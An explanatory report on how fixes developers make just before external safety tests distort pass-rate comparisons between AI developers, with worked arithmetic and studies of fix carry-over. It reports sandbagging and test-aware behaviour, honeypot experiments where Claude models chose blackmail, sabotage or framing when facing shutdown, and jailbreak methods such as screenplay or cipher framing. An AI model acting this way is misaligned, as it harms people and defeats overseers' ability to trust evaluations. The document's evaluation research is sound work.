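# How Fixes Made Just Before Outside Testing Distort Safety Comparisons Between AI Developers

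## External safety tests and the fixes that precede them

In an external safety test, an organization other than the developer tests an AI model. This *external evaluator* may be a government institute, a nonprofit, a company or a rival developer. It puts the model in situations where a badly behaved model would do harm, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, and counts how often the model behaves acceptably. The result is often published as a percentage, which readers use to compare developers.

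Developers also test their own models and repair much of what they find. A *pre-test fix* is a change a developer makes to a model or its safeguards before an outside test to remove known failures. *Safeguards* are the trained refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop harmful use. A pre-test fix may make the model safer for all its users, or it may do little except raise the score on the coming test, and the published percentage looks the same in both cases. If one developer has made many fixes and another only a few, comparing their scores can mislead even when both scores are accurate.

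### How a test runs

The developer first gives the evaluator access to a version of the model, usually through an API, a connection over which the evaluator's software sends inputs and receives answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes most outside evaluations to date this way. The version is often a *snapshot*, a copy of the model saved at some point in its training. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave evaluators early snapshots of GPT-5, and those working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what the model can do, while tests with them measure how well the safeguards hold, and most pre-test fixes affect the results of the second kind.

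External testers get little time with models before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers and found that the longest continuous access before release was two to three weeks for GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found no mention of external testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it covered. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that by July 2026 some testers had only days, and researchers often shared a single connection with a cap on its use.

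The evaluator then runs its test. Some tests consist of fixed items, each a prompt or a scripted scenario with a rule for what counts as acceptable behaviour. Others have people attack the model and improvise. The attackers look for a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Gray Swan, a testing company, uses both methods. It writes its own test items and keeps them private, and it has run 19 public attack competitions since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

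Next, the evaluator's staff or a second AI model working from written criteria usually grades the answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, Google DeepMind's own experts reviewed the outputs that outsiders had collected, rated how harmful they were and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

The *pass rate*, calculated from the grades, is the share of test items on which the model behaves acceptably, and the failure rate is the share on which it doesn't. Gray Swan publishes failure rates. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, equivalent to pass rates of 98.6% and 94.3%. Nothing in the published figures suggests that a pre-test fix produced the gap, but they wouldn't reveal it if one had.

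When an evaluator tests a model before its release, the developer usually has a say in what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and approves their publications in advance, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay assessors regardless of their results, and some decline the money. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI issued in September 2026 would also give developers time to fix problems before assessors' findings about them are published.

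### Who the evaluators are, and why they get in

The two government bodies that matter most in the English-speaking world are Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the science ministry, and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. CAISSI's staff were recently asked to also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

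METR, a nonprofit that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is probably the best-known private evaluator. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Developers sometimes test one another's models. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, helped evaluate GPT-5.

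Nearly all of this testing depends on the developer's consent. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, adding that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side." The developers' safety policies also give them discretion over external evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise of it "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

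Some rules are firmer, but they have gaps. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must use qualified outside evaluators unless they can show that the model is as safe as an existing one or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Illinois requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, which checks compliance with the statute and need not produce a score for any model. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

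Internal access for outside evaluators is also becoming more common. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has since begun to give a METR team the access an employee would have. Evaluators inside the company could in principle see which failures the developer fixed and when, which they can't see if they only test the fixed model through an API.

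### Where fixes fall between internal testing and release

A developer usually knows a good deal about a model's failures before outside testing begins. Its staff attack successive snapshots of the model during training, and many developers pay outsiders for jailbreaks through bug bounties. Some of this work is now automated. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated attack system that the company compared with bug bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed what all the bounty participants found together, and Anthropic marked the goal as complete in October.

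Tools like this increase the *known share*, the fraction of a model's failures, on the test or in use, that the developer knew of before the test. They also let the developer fix more. Suppose the internal team discovers that a model will explain how to make a toxin if the user asks for the explanation as dialogue in a screenplay. The developer can train the model on several thousand screenplay requests with refusals as the correct answers, or install a filter that looks for them. Neither takes long. The evaluator then receives the repaired model, runs its test and reports back, after which the developer may make further changes before release. (Changes at that late stage are not pre-test fixes, though they raise a problem of their own, since the public then receives a model that nobody outside has tested.)

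*Carry-over* is the extent to which a fix also removes failures it was not aimed at. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to explain toxins when the request is framed as a screenplay. With full carry-over, the model would also refuse the request in any other form, such as a poem, while with none it would refuse only the screenplay version.

Pre-test fixes are easy to confuse with data contamination, which also distorts scores. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines contamination as training on benchmark questions that later serve to test the model. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous quantities of internet text, which includes published test items. A pre-test fix is a deliberate response to a failure, and a developer can make one without having seen any test items. The usual protection against contamination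 is a *held-out suite*, a set of test items that the developer has not seen and cannot train or tune against. It gives less protection against fixes, because a developer that has found the screenplay trick on its own and fixed the weakness will do well on a secret item that uses the same trick. Fixes and contamination overlap when a developer runs a public test and then trains on the items its model failed.

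In OpenAI's usage, a model is sandbagging when it detects a test and intentionally underperforms or hides what it can do. This requires *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. A model with this ability might also behave better under test than in ordinary use, so its pass rate would overstate its safety even though the developer had fixed nothing. In that case only the model's behavior changes during the test, whereas a pre-test fix changes the model itself and lasts into release. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that statistical models fitted to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks can detect naive forms of sandbagging, but such methods would not obviously detect a fix.

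Pre-test fixes are hardest to distinguish from ordinary safety training. Developers routinely construct inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them, which is called adversarial training, and they choose what to train on partly based on test results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the focus of the next round of safety training among the decisions that evaluations inform. A pre-test fix targets a particular list of known failures and is made before an outside test. These are differences of degree, so a developer could honestly describe the same work as a pre-test fix or as ordinary safety training.

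In Anthropic's account of testing its Claude 4 models, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist saw the same evaluations run on many snapshots, with the results guiding training, and inferred an unstated rule of continuing until enough evaluations passed. If a developer follows such a rule, the model it releases is guaranteed to mostly pass, so the developer's own pass rate provides little new information. An outside test provides more, but only to the extent that it covers failures the developer had not already looked for and removed.

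### Two questions put to the same number

People use pass rates to decide whether a release is acceptable now and to compare the safety of different developers' models. Anthropic, for example, uses evaluations when deciding whether a model is ready to deploy. Public rankings are used for comparison, such as the index announced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose between models.

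Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that a test result can be valid and still not support a broader claim based on it. Pre-test fixes are a good example. Suppose an evaluator requires a pass rate of 90%, and a developer's fixes raise its model's score from 95% to 98% without benefiting users. The model passes with or without the fixes, so they don't affect whether it is accepted. But if a rival that made no fixes scored 96%, the fixes move the first developer from behind the rival to ahead of it.

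Acceptance decisions are also more reliable because they often depend on whether a specific danger remains, such as a known jailbreak for weapons advice that still works on the model about to ship. If the developer has blocked that jailbreak, the model is acceptable in that respect, regardless of when the fix was made. Acceptance decisions can still be wrong, because a model may score just above the passing threshold thanks to fixes that work only on inputs resembling the test.

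Customers and governments care about the *failure rate in use*, the share of comparable real situations in which the released model behaves unacceptably. Nobody can observe that rate before release, so the test's pass rate serves as a proxy. Comparing developers this way works only if a given failure rate on the test corresponds to roughly the same failure rate in use, whoever built the model. Fixes disrupt that relation whenever developers differ in their known share or in how far their fixes carry over. At worst, they cause a *rank reversal*, in which the developer with the better test score has the higher failure rate in use.

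Safety comparisons have other problems besides fixes. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results difficult to compare. A gap of about the same size for every developer would not change their ranking, but fixes are a reason to expect the size to differ between developers.

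### The case for fixing before the test

Pre-test fixes are still legitimate, since the purpose of testing is to find failures and repair them. A developer that knows its model would help with a biological weapon should fix the fault, even if doing so distorts a measurement.

If a developer submitted the unrepaired model for outside testing and made the fixes afterwards but before release, the fixes would not affect the score and users would be just as safe. However, the evaluator would have tested a model that nobody is going to use, and the urgent question of whether the released model is acceptable would go unanswered.

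Leaving known vulnerabilities in place would also waste the evaluator's time. Outside testers may have only a few days and limited access, and rediscovering what the developer already knows leaves them less time to look for new problems. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving adversarial testers documentation of known vulnerabilities "to avoid redundant effort". Removing the vulnerabilities beforehand prevents that redundancy more thoroughly. Outside testers do find new problems when they look for them. During three weeks at Anthropic, METR found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

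If fixes remove about as large a share of failures in use as they do on the test, a developer that searches harder for its own failures and repairs more of them is safer and should score higher. The developer can check the share removed on the test before the evaluator arrives, but it mostly has to guess the share removed in use.

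## How a fix before the test changes pass rates and rankings

Simple arithmetic shows how much a pre-test fix can distort a comparison between developers and when it ranks the wrong developer first. The model below is simplified, uses invented numbers, and does not come from any published source.

### The arithmetic of one fix

Suppose developer A's model behaves unacceptably on 200 of 1,000 outside test items and would do so in 200 of 1,000 comparable real situations with ordinary users, a failure rate of 20% in both. A's staff have attacked the model with the kinds of prompts evaluators like to use, so they already know the weaknesses behind 160 of the test failures, a known share of 80%. They know the causes of only 20 of the 200 failures with ordinary users, or 10%.

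A now trains the model on the failures it knows about. The fix removes 90% of those failures but carries over only slightly to others, removing 10% of them. On the test, it removes 144 of the 160 known failures and 4 of the 40 others, leaving 52. In use, it removes 18 of the 20 known failures and 18 of the 180 others, leaving 164. The failure rate therefore falls from 20% to 5.2% on the test but only from 20% to 16.4% in real situations, so the test score greatly overstates how much safer users are.

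To put this in symbols, let f be the failure rate before the fix, kT the known share on the test and kU the known share in use. Let r be the share of known failures that the fix removes, and g the share of other failures that it removes. Then:

failure rate on the test = f[1 − r·kT − g(1 − kT)]

failure rate in use = f[1 − r·kU − g(1 − kU)]

Subtracting the first from the second gives the amount by which the test flatters the model:

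rate in use − rate on the test = f(r − g)(kT − kU)

For developer A this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.112, the 11.2 points between 5.2% and 16.4%.

Because the gap is a product, it vanishes if either bracket is zero. If the fix carries over fully, g equals r, and it doesn't matter which failures the developer knew of. If the developer knew no more about test failures than about other failures, kT equals kU. The fix can then be as narrow as you like and the score will still be accurate, because a narrow fix helps equally little in both places. (Held-out suites are an attempt to bring this second condition about.)

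The gap can also be negative. A developer that works mainly from user complaints may know more about failures in use than about those an evaluator will test for. If A's two known shares were swapped, its model would fail 16.4% of the test and 5.2% of real situations, so the test would make the model look less safe than it is.

### Two developers compared

Developer B makes no fix, and its model fails 12% of the time both on the test and in use. Developer A's model fails 5.2% of the test, so A ranks first by a wide margin. But A's model fails in 16.4% of real situations, so a customer who chose it because of its score would get the worse model.

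The result depends heavily on how much the fix also reduces failures it was not aimed at. If A's fix removes 90% of all failures, A fails 2% of the test and 2% of real situations, so its first-place ranking is accurate.

| Case | A, test | A, in use | B, test | B, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither makes a fix | 20% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Only A makes a fix, little carry-over (g = 0.1) | 5.2% | 16.4% | 12% | 12% |
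| Only A makes a fix, full carry-over (g = 0.9) | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Both make the same fix, little carry-over | 5.2% | 16.4% | 3.1% | 9.8% |

If both developers make the same fix, with the same known shares, the fix multiplies both test failure rates by 0.26, so B stays ahead. But the gap on the test shrinks from 8 points to about 2, which makes the two models look nearly equal, while the gap in use is still 6.6 points.

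Researchers who measure what models can do sometimes give them all the same preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that a model may outscore another because it has had more exposure to the type of task. It describes a remedy called train-before-test, in which evaluators train every model on the task first. In the example, giving B's model the fix that A's already has would restore the right order. However, the paper finds that on reasoning tasks the comparison becomes very sensitive to the choice of training data. A safety evaluator who retrained the models would also be scoring versions that nobody plans to release.

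### When the ranking reverses

With A's numbers, any rival that makes no fix and fails between 5.2% and 16.4% of the time will rank behind A despite being safer in use. Outside that range, the test ranks A and the rival correctly.

For A to deserve first place over B, its fix would have to remove about 34% of the failures it was not aimed at, instead of 10%, or A would have to learn more about how its model fails in use. If the fix still removes only 10% of the failures it was not aimed at, A's failure rate drops below B's 12% once A knows more than 37.5% of its failures, whether in the test or in use. A therefore ranks ahead of B in the test but behind it in use when A knows more than 37.5% of its test failures and less than 37.5% of its failures in use.

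When both developers make fixes, their ranking depends on their original failure rates and on the expression in square brackets, s, which is the fraction of failures that remain after the fixes. A ranks first on the test if A's original failure rate divided by B's is smaller than B's s divided by A's s on the test. A is worse in use if the same ratio of original rates is larger than B's s divided by A's s in use. In the example, the ratio of original rates is 20/12, or 1.67, and B's s divided by A's is 3.85 on the test and 1.22 in use, so A ranks first on the test but is worse in use.

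The test reverses the true ranking only if the developer with the fix started out substantially worse. If A had started at 13% instead of 20%, its narrow fix would have brought its failure rate in use down to 10.7%, below B's 12%, and A's higher rank would have been correct. This error is therefore less likely to reverse the order of developers of similar quality, although the test would still greatly exaggerate A's lead.

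Another developer, C, fixed nothing, and its model failed 5.2% of the time from the beginning. C and A get identical results, yet C's model fails in use about a third as often as A's.

### Why a larger test does not help

A test result can be far from the real failure rate in use even when its margin of error is narrow. Evaluators often report this margin, and readers may take a narrow one as a sign that the result is trustworthy. The usual standard error of a failure rate p measured on n items is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 500 items and a measured rate of 5.2%, it is about 1 percentage point, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 7%. A's real failure rate in use is 16.4%, about 11 standard errors above the measured rate.

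Adding more items would make the wrong score look more reliable. With 5,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the interval narrows around the same wrong number. The margin of error describes how much the score would vary if the evaluator drew another sample of similar items, and A's fix works on those items too. With 500 items each, A leads B by 6.8 points with a standard error of 1.8, so an evaluator using a standard significance test would also conclude with great confidence that A's model is safer.

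### Where the assumptions break down

The calculation assumes that, before the fix, a model fails equally often on the test and in use. A test made up of attacks will usually produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use. This doesn't affect the ranking if the difference is proportionally the same for every developer. If all models failed a tenth as often in use as assumed, A would fail in 1.64% of real situations and B in 1.2%, and A would still wrongly rank first. If the proportion varies between developers, the scores can be misleading even when no developer makes a fix.

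Software engineers have good reason to expect the relation between failure rates in testing and in use to vary. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) point out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that unless testers sample inputs as they occur in use, the chance of a failure on the test bears "no necessary relation" to the chance in operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

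Severity is a bigger omission, since a rude answer and a working recipe for nerve gas count as one failure each in the model. Suppose a tenth of each developer's original failures are severe, and A concentrated on finding those. It knows of 80% of the severe failures in use and only about 2% of the rest, which still gives an overall known share of 10%. After the fix, A's model fails severely in 0.5% of real situations and B's in 1.2%. A's model is worse overall but fails severely less often, so a reader who cares mainly about catastrophic misuse should prefer it. Frankl and colleagues also leave out severity, and suggest applying their results separately to classes of failure with similar consequences. Evaluators could likewise report a separate pass rate for each class.

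The standard errors above also assume that items are independent, meaning that failing one item does not make failing another more likely. Safety tests often break this assumption because their writers produce many variants of each scenario. If 500 items are 50 scenarios in ten versions each, and the model passes or fails all ten together, the standard error for A rises from 1 point to about 3. A's lead over B could then be due to chance. Fixes make this grouping matter more, because a fix for one trick can turn a whole group of related items from failures into passes.

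*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that wrongly assuming that tests are independent sometimes has almost no effect on a reliability claim and sometimes has an effect too large to ignore. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. This problem is separate from the bias caused by fixes, so an evaluator comparing developers could correct the margin of error for clustering and still rank them in the wrong order.

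Finally, a fix may create new failures. Training a model to refuse more requests in one area, for example, could make it behave worse in another. A negative g in the formula represents this. If A's fix makes the failures it didn't target 10% more common, A fails only 6% of the test but 20% of real situations, the same real-world failure rate as before the fix.

### Estimating reliability after a repair

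Software engineers have studied for decades how to judge a program after its makers fix the faults found in testing. Their standard tools are software reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures recorded during testing to estimate the program's current and future reliability. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) names several, including the Jelinski-Moranda and Littlewood-Verrall models. It describes the usual assumption that repairs are perfect and never add new faults.

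Reliability growth models also need test inputs that are statistically representative of use. If the outside test meets that condition, the developer can't know the test's failures any better than it knows failures in use, so kT equals kU and the distortion disappears. The models' assumptions therefore rule out the central problem with pre-test fixes, and an evaluator can't simply apply these models to a safety test built from attacks.

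The number of repairs is a poor measure of how much a system's reliability has improved. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, although total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so each later repair removes a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that announces hundreds of fixes may therefore have removed only problems that users would almost never have met.

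#### Searching where the test will look

Frankl and colleagues' model is the closest to the formula above. They compare operational testing, in which inputs arrive as they would in use, with debug testing, in which testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures. They divide a program's failures into regions, each a set of inputs that a single repair fixes. If a region causes failures in use at rate q, and one debug test hits it with probability d, then T tests all miss it with probability (1 − d)^T. The expected failure rate after all repairs is the sum of q(1 − d)^T over the regions.

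This may help explain A's lopsided known shares. Suppose its model has two weaknesses, a jailbreak and a tendency to give dangerous advice late in long conversations. Each attempt by A's red team has a 5% chance of exposing the jailbreak and a 0.1% chance of exposing the bad advice. 100 attempts give the team a 99% chance of finding the jailbreak and about a 10% chance of finding the bad advice. If the jailbreak accounts for 80% of failures on the outside test but 1% of those in use, the expected known share is 81% on the test and 10% in use. This gap can arise simply because the red team and the evaluator search in the same places.

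More debug testing doesn't necessarily help users. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one common failure region and 19 rare ones, which together make it fail 0.29% of the time. Debug testing finds the common one quickly, but after 10,000 tests it has on average found none of the others, and the program still fails 0.19% of the time. The same number of operational tests would reduce the rate to 0.07%. In the worst case, which they call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and removing failures that hardly affect reliability.

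Debug testing is still important when failures in operation are extremely rare, because operational tests almost never produce one and targeted search is the only hope of further improvement. This is probably true of help for biological weapons, where a developer can't wait for a representative sample of users to reveal the problem. A therefore has reason to keep attacking its own model, but that doesn't make A's score an estimate of the model's failure rate in use.

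#### How much credit a repair deserves

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wants 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. Suppose the software fails on the 1,000th demand and the developer repairs the fault. Littlewood and Wright count that failure against the repaired program and require another 5,635 demands without a failure, rather than the 4,602 required if it were treated as new.

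They assume, in effect, that the repair achieved nothing, because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the overall failure rate, and the contribution may have been tiny. They also observe that a developer who could keep retaking the original test would eventually pass it without fixing any faults, a problem related to choosing the best of several model versions.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) take an even stricter approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They let the assessor state only a few broad beliefs about the software's reliability, then assume the worst case consistent with those beliefs. For one requirement, a program with a single past failure needs a total of 9,229 demands under Littlewood and Wright's approach and 52,320 under Salako and Muhammad's.

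*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an assessor can claim about a replacement before testing it. An assessor who is certain that the replacement is no worse than the old system can safely claim only the old failure rate. If the assessor is only 90% confident of this, the safe claim is a higher failure rate, because the remaining 10% has to cover the possibility that the replacement always fails. For developer A, whose original failure rate was 20%, the claim would be an expected failure rate of up to 28%.

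Such caution makes sense when deciding whether to switch on a reactor, but it is a poor way to rank developers. If an evaluator gave no credit for fixes, it would compare A's original 20% with B's 12% and put B first. That order is right if A's fix is narrow, but if the fix carries over fully, A fails 2% of the time and would still rank behind B, which fails six times as often. Developers would also have less reason to fix problems if doing so never improved their rank. And the evaluator would need A's failure rate before the fix, which it can't learn by testing the fixed model.

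American defense engineers give partial credit for fixes instead. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes how they test a system, analyze its failures and fix the causes. For each type of failure they fix, they use expert judgment or past data to estimate a "fix effectiveness factor", the proportion by which the fix reduces the rate of that failure. This factor corresponds to r. Hall (2008) developed methods of this kind for systems that either work or fail on each trial. A pass rate likewise counts each trial of a model as a pass or a failure.

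The National Research Council warns that these projections are too optimistic if they ignore types of failure that testing has not yet revealed. It also cites simulations of an older method that discounted past failures once engineers had repaired the cause. In them, the method strongly overestimated reliability, especially when the true improvement was modest. A's fix also brings only a modest improvement, lowering the failure rate in use from 20% to 16.4%.

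Defense planners allow for some of this optimism. In one planning example, a system has to reach 90 hours between failures in the developer's own tests because the planners expect only 81 in the operational test that follows. A uniform discount like this could help an evaluator decide whether a model is acceptable, but it can't correct a ranking because it leaves the order unchanged. Correcting a ranking would require a separate adjustment for each fix, and an estimate of r is not enough to calculate one. Whether A deserves first place depends on g, which an evaluator can learn only by testing the model on failures the fix didn't target.

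## Whether fixes carry over to failures that were not targeted

The arithmetic above used an invented value for g, the share of untargeted failures that a fix removes. Researchers can measure something close to g by repairing one set of failures in a model and counting how many failures in another set disappear. Their results range from nearly complete carry-over to a slight increase in other failures.

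### Tuning on one benchmark or on several

In 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents repair ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores and tried again. It knew the names of three to five benchmarks for the failure and tried to raise the scores on all of them, but it never saw their test items.

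A developer that knows which benchmarks an evaluator favours is in much the same position. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed. On a benchmark that reports a pass rate, this equals the share of failures removed, so the figures are rough estimates of r and g. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on only one.

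The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method that topped the agents' leaderboard beat the unrepaired model. The researchers then ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios meant to bring out the bad behaviour and a judge model grades the conversation. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation.

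Some of these hidden benchmarks were a harder check than others. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data a model processes, the hidden benchmark switched to agents using tools. For power seeking, it used more games from the collection the agents had already tuned on. Success on those games shows carry-over only to quite similar situations.

Chen and colleagues then scored agents on one benchmark at a time to test whether the variety of benchmarks was responsible. A team scored only on Open Prompt Injection closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same repaired model closed 2.0% of the distance on one and got worse on the other (−11.9%). If developer A's fix had removed 70.9% of the failures it targeted and 2% of the others, A would have failed 8.6% of the test and 18.2% of real situations, and would still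 have ranked ahead of B.

The researchers repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. Together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the distance for the HarmBench team, 24.2% for the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% for the StrongREJECT team. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three measures it had not been tuned for, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. One of those measures was how many harmless prompts the model still answered, so a loss in helpfulness could have offset a gain in resisting jailbreaks in the average.

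#### Higher scores and better audits

Even when agents tuned on several benchmarks, the method with the highest leaderboard score was not always the safest. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from four points on the leaderboard, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, worse than the unrepaired model's 7.5, while one near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the unrepaired model scored 8.7 and a method near the middle scored 2.5. The winner did only slightly better, at 2.1.

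Benchmark scores therefore separated poor fixes from decent ones but were little help in identifying the best of the decent fixes. This is a problem for ranking leading developers, who will probably all have made decent fixes. Luck may explain some of the pattern, since the winner is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. The researchers warn that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains really level off.

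The main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the researchers didn't test whether they survive extensive further training. In a separate trial, agents repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and came close to the released model's score on a Petri audit. Because the agents were optimising for that audit, the result is stronger evidence about r than about g.

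### Training on cases that resemble the test

Anthropic has compared narrow and broad fixes on its own models. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas called honeypots, which tempt a model with an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, an AI agent learns from company email that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and it can try blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of fixing this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

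They first generated scenarios much like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions prompting the model to discuss its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. These transcripts showed the same good conduct but explained the reasons for it, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this data brought it down to about 1%.

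In a very different dataset, called "difficult advice", a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant what to do, so the AI itself is never tempted. Training on three million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Although this fix wasn't aimed at honeypots, it removed around 95% of the failures on them, far more than the 34% that developer A needed to deserve first place.

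In a separate automated audit covering many sorts of misbehaviour, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score of the models compared. Kutasov and colleagues call the test-like training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

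By May 2026, Anthropic had trained only two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero and Claude Opus 4.5's was zero, so the blackmail test hardly distinguishes them. Yet in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. This resembles the earlier example in which developers A and C had identical scores but very different failure rates in use, although Opus 4.5 is a different model whose training also differed in other ways.

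This evidence is weaker because Kutasov and colleagues used the honeypot tests to compare many variants of their datasets. The difficult-advice data contained no honeypots, but the honeypot score still influenced which dataset the researchers judged best. The separate audit is therefore better evidence, though Anthropic designed and ran it too, and other developers' models may respond differently.

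Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on a problem when the problem is narrow, such as a specific jailbreak. But they regard blackmail in a honeypot as a symptom of a broader fault that training on more honeypots probably wouldn't fix.

### How far a patch reaches around a jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), researchers at Anthropic, measured carry-over for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They tested how well a developer could block an attack after seeing it only once or a few times. For each of six attack strategies, they had a language model write 1,000 imitations of the observed attacks, then used these to build five kinds of defence. The best was a filter, a small language model they trained to recognise such prompts before they reached the main model.

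Given one example of each strategy, the filter cut the number of successful attacks by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for unfamiliar variants. A defence that searched prompts for fixed patterns of text also worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on the variants. The number of imitations made a large difference to the best defence, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

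With carry-over this high, A's ranking would be right. If A's fix removed 99.6% of targeted failures and 93.6% of the others, A would fail 0.3% of the test and 1.2% of real situations. But the unfamiliar attacks were all modifications of strategies already used on the filter. In one case, the filter was given harmful requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. The experiment didn't include a seventh strategy unrelated to the first six, the kind a developer's own attackers are most likely to have missed.

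#### When a fix blocks too much

A fix that makes a model refuse every request carries over perfectly to other harmful prompts, so measuring g on harmful prompts alone can make a crude fix look excellent. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test that also checks for such fixes. They put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models and, after automatic filtering and manual review, kept 400 answers that gave real help with something harmful, 50 from each model. Each answer is a confirmed failure and so a suitable target for repair.

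For each failure, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless look-alikes. Five of the look-alikes kept the structure of the original request but asked for something innocent, and the other five reused its alarming words in a harmless question. A good fix should make the model refuse the original request and its variants but still answer the look-alikes.

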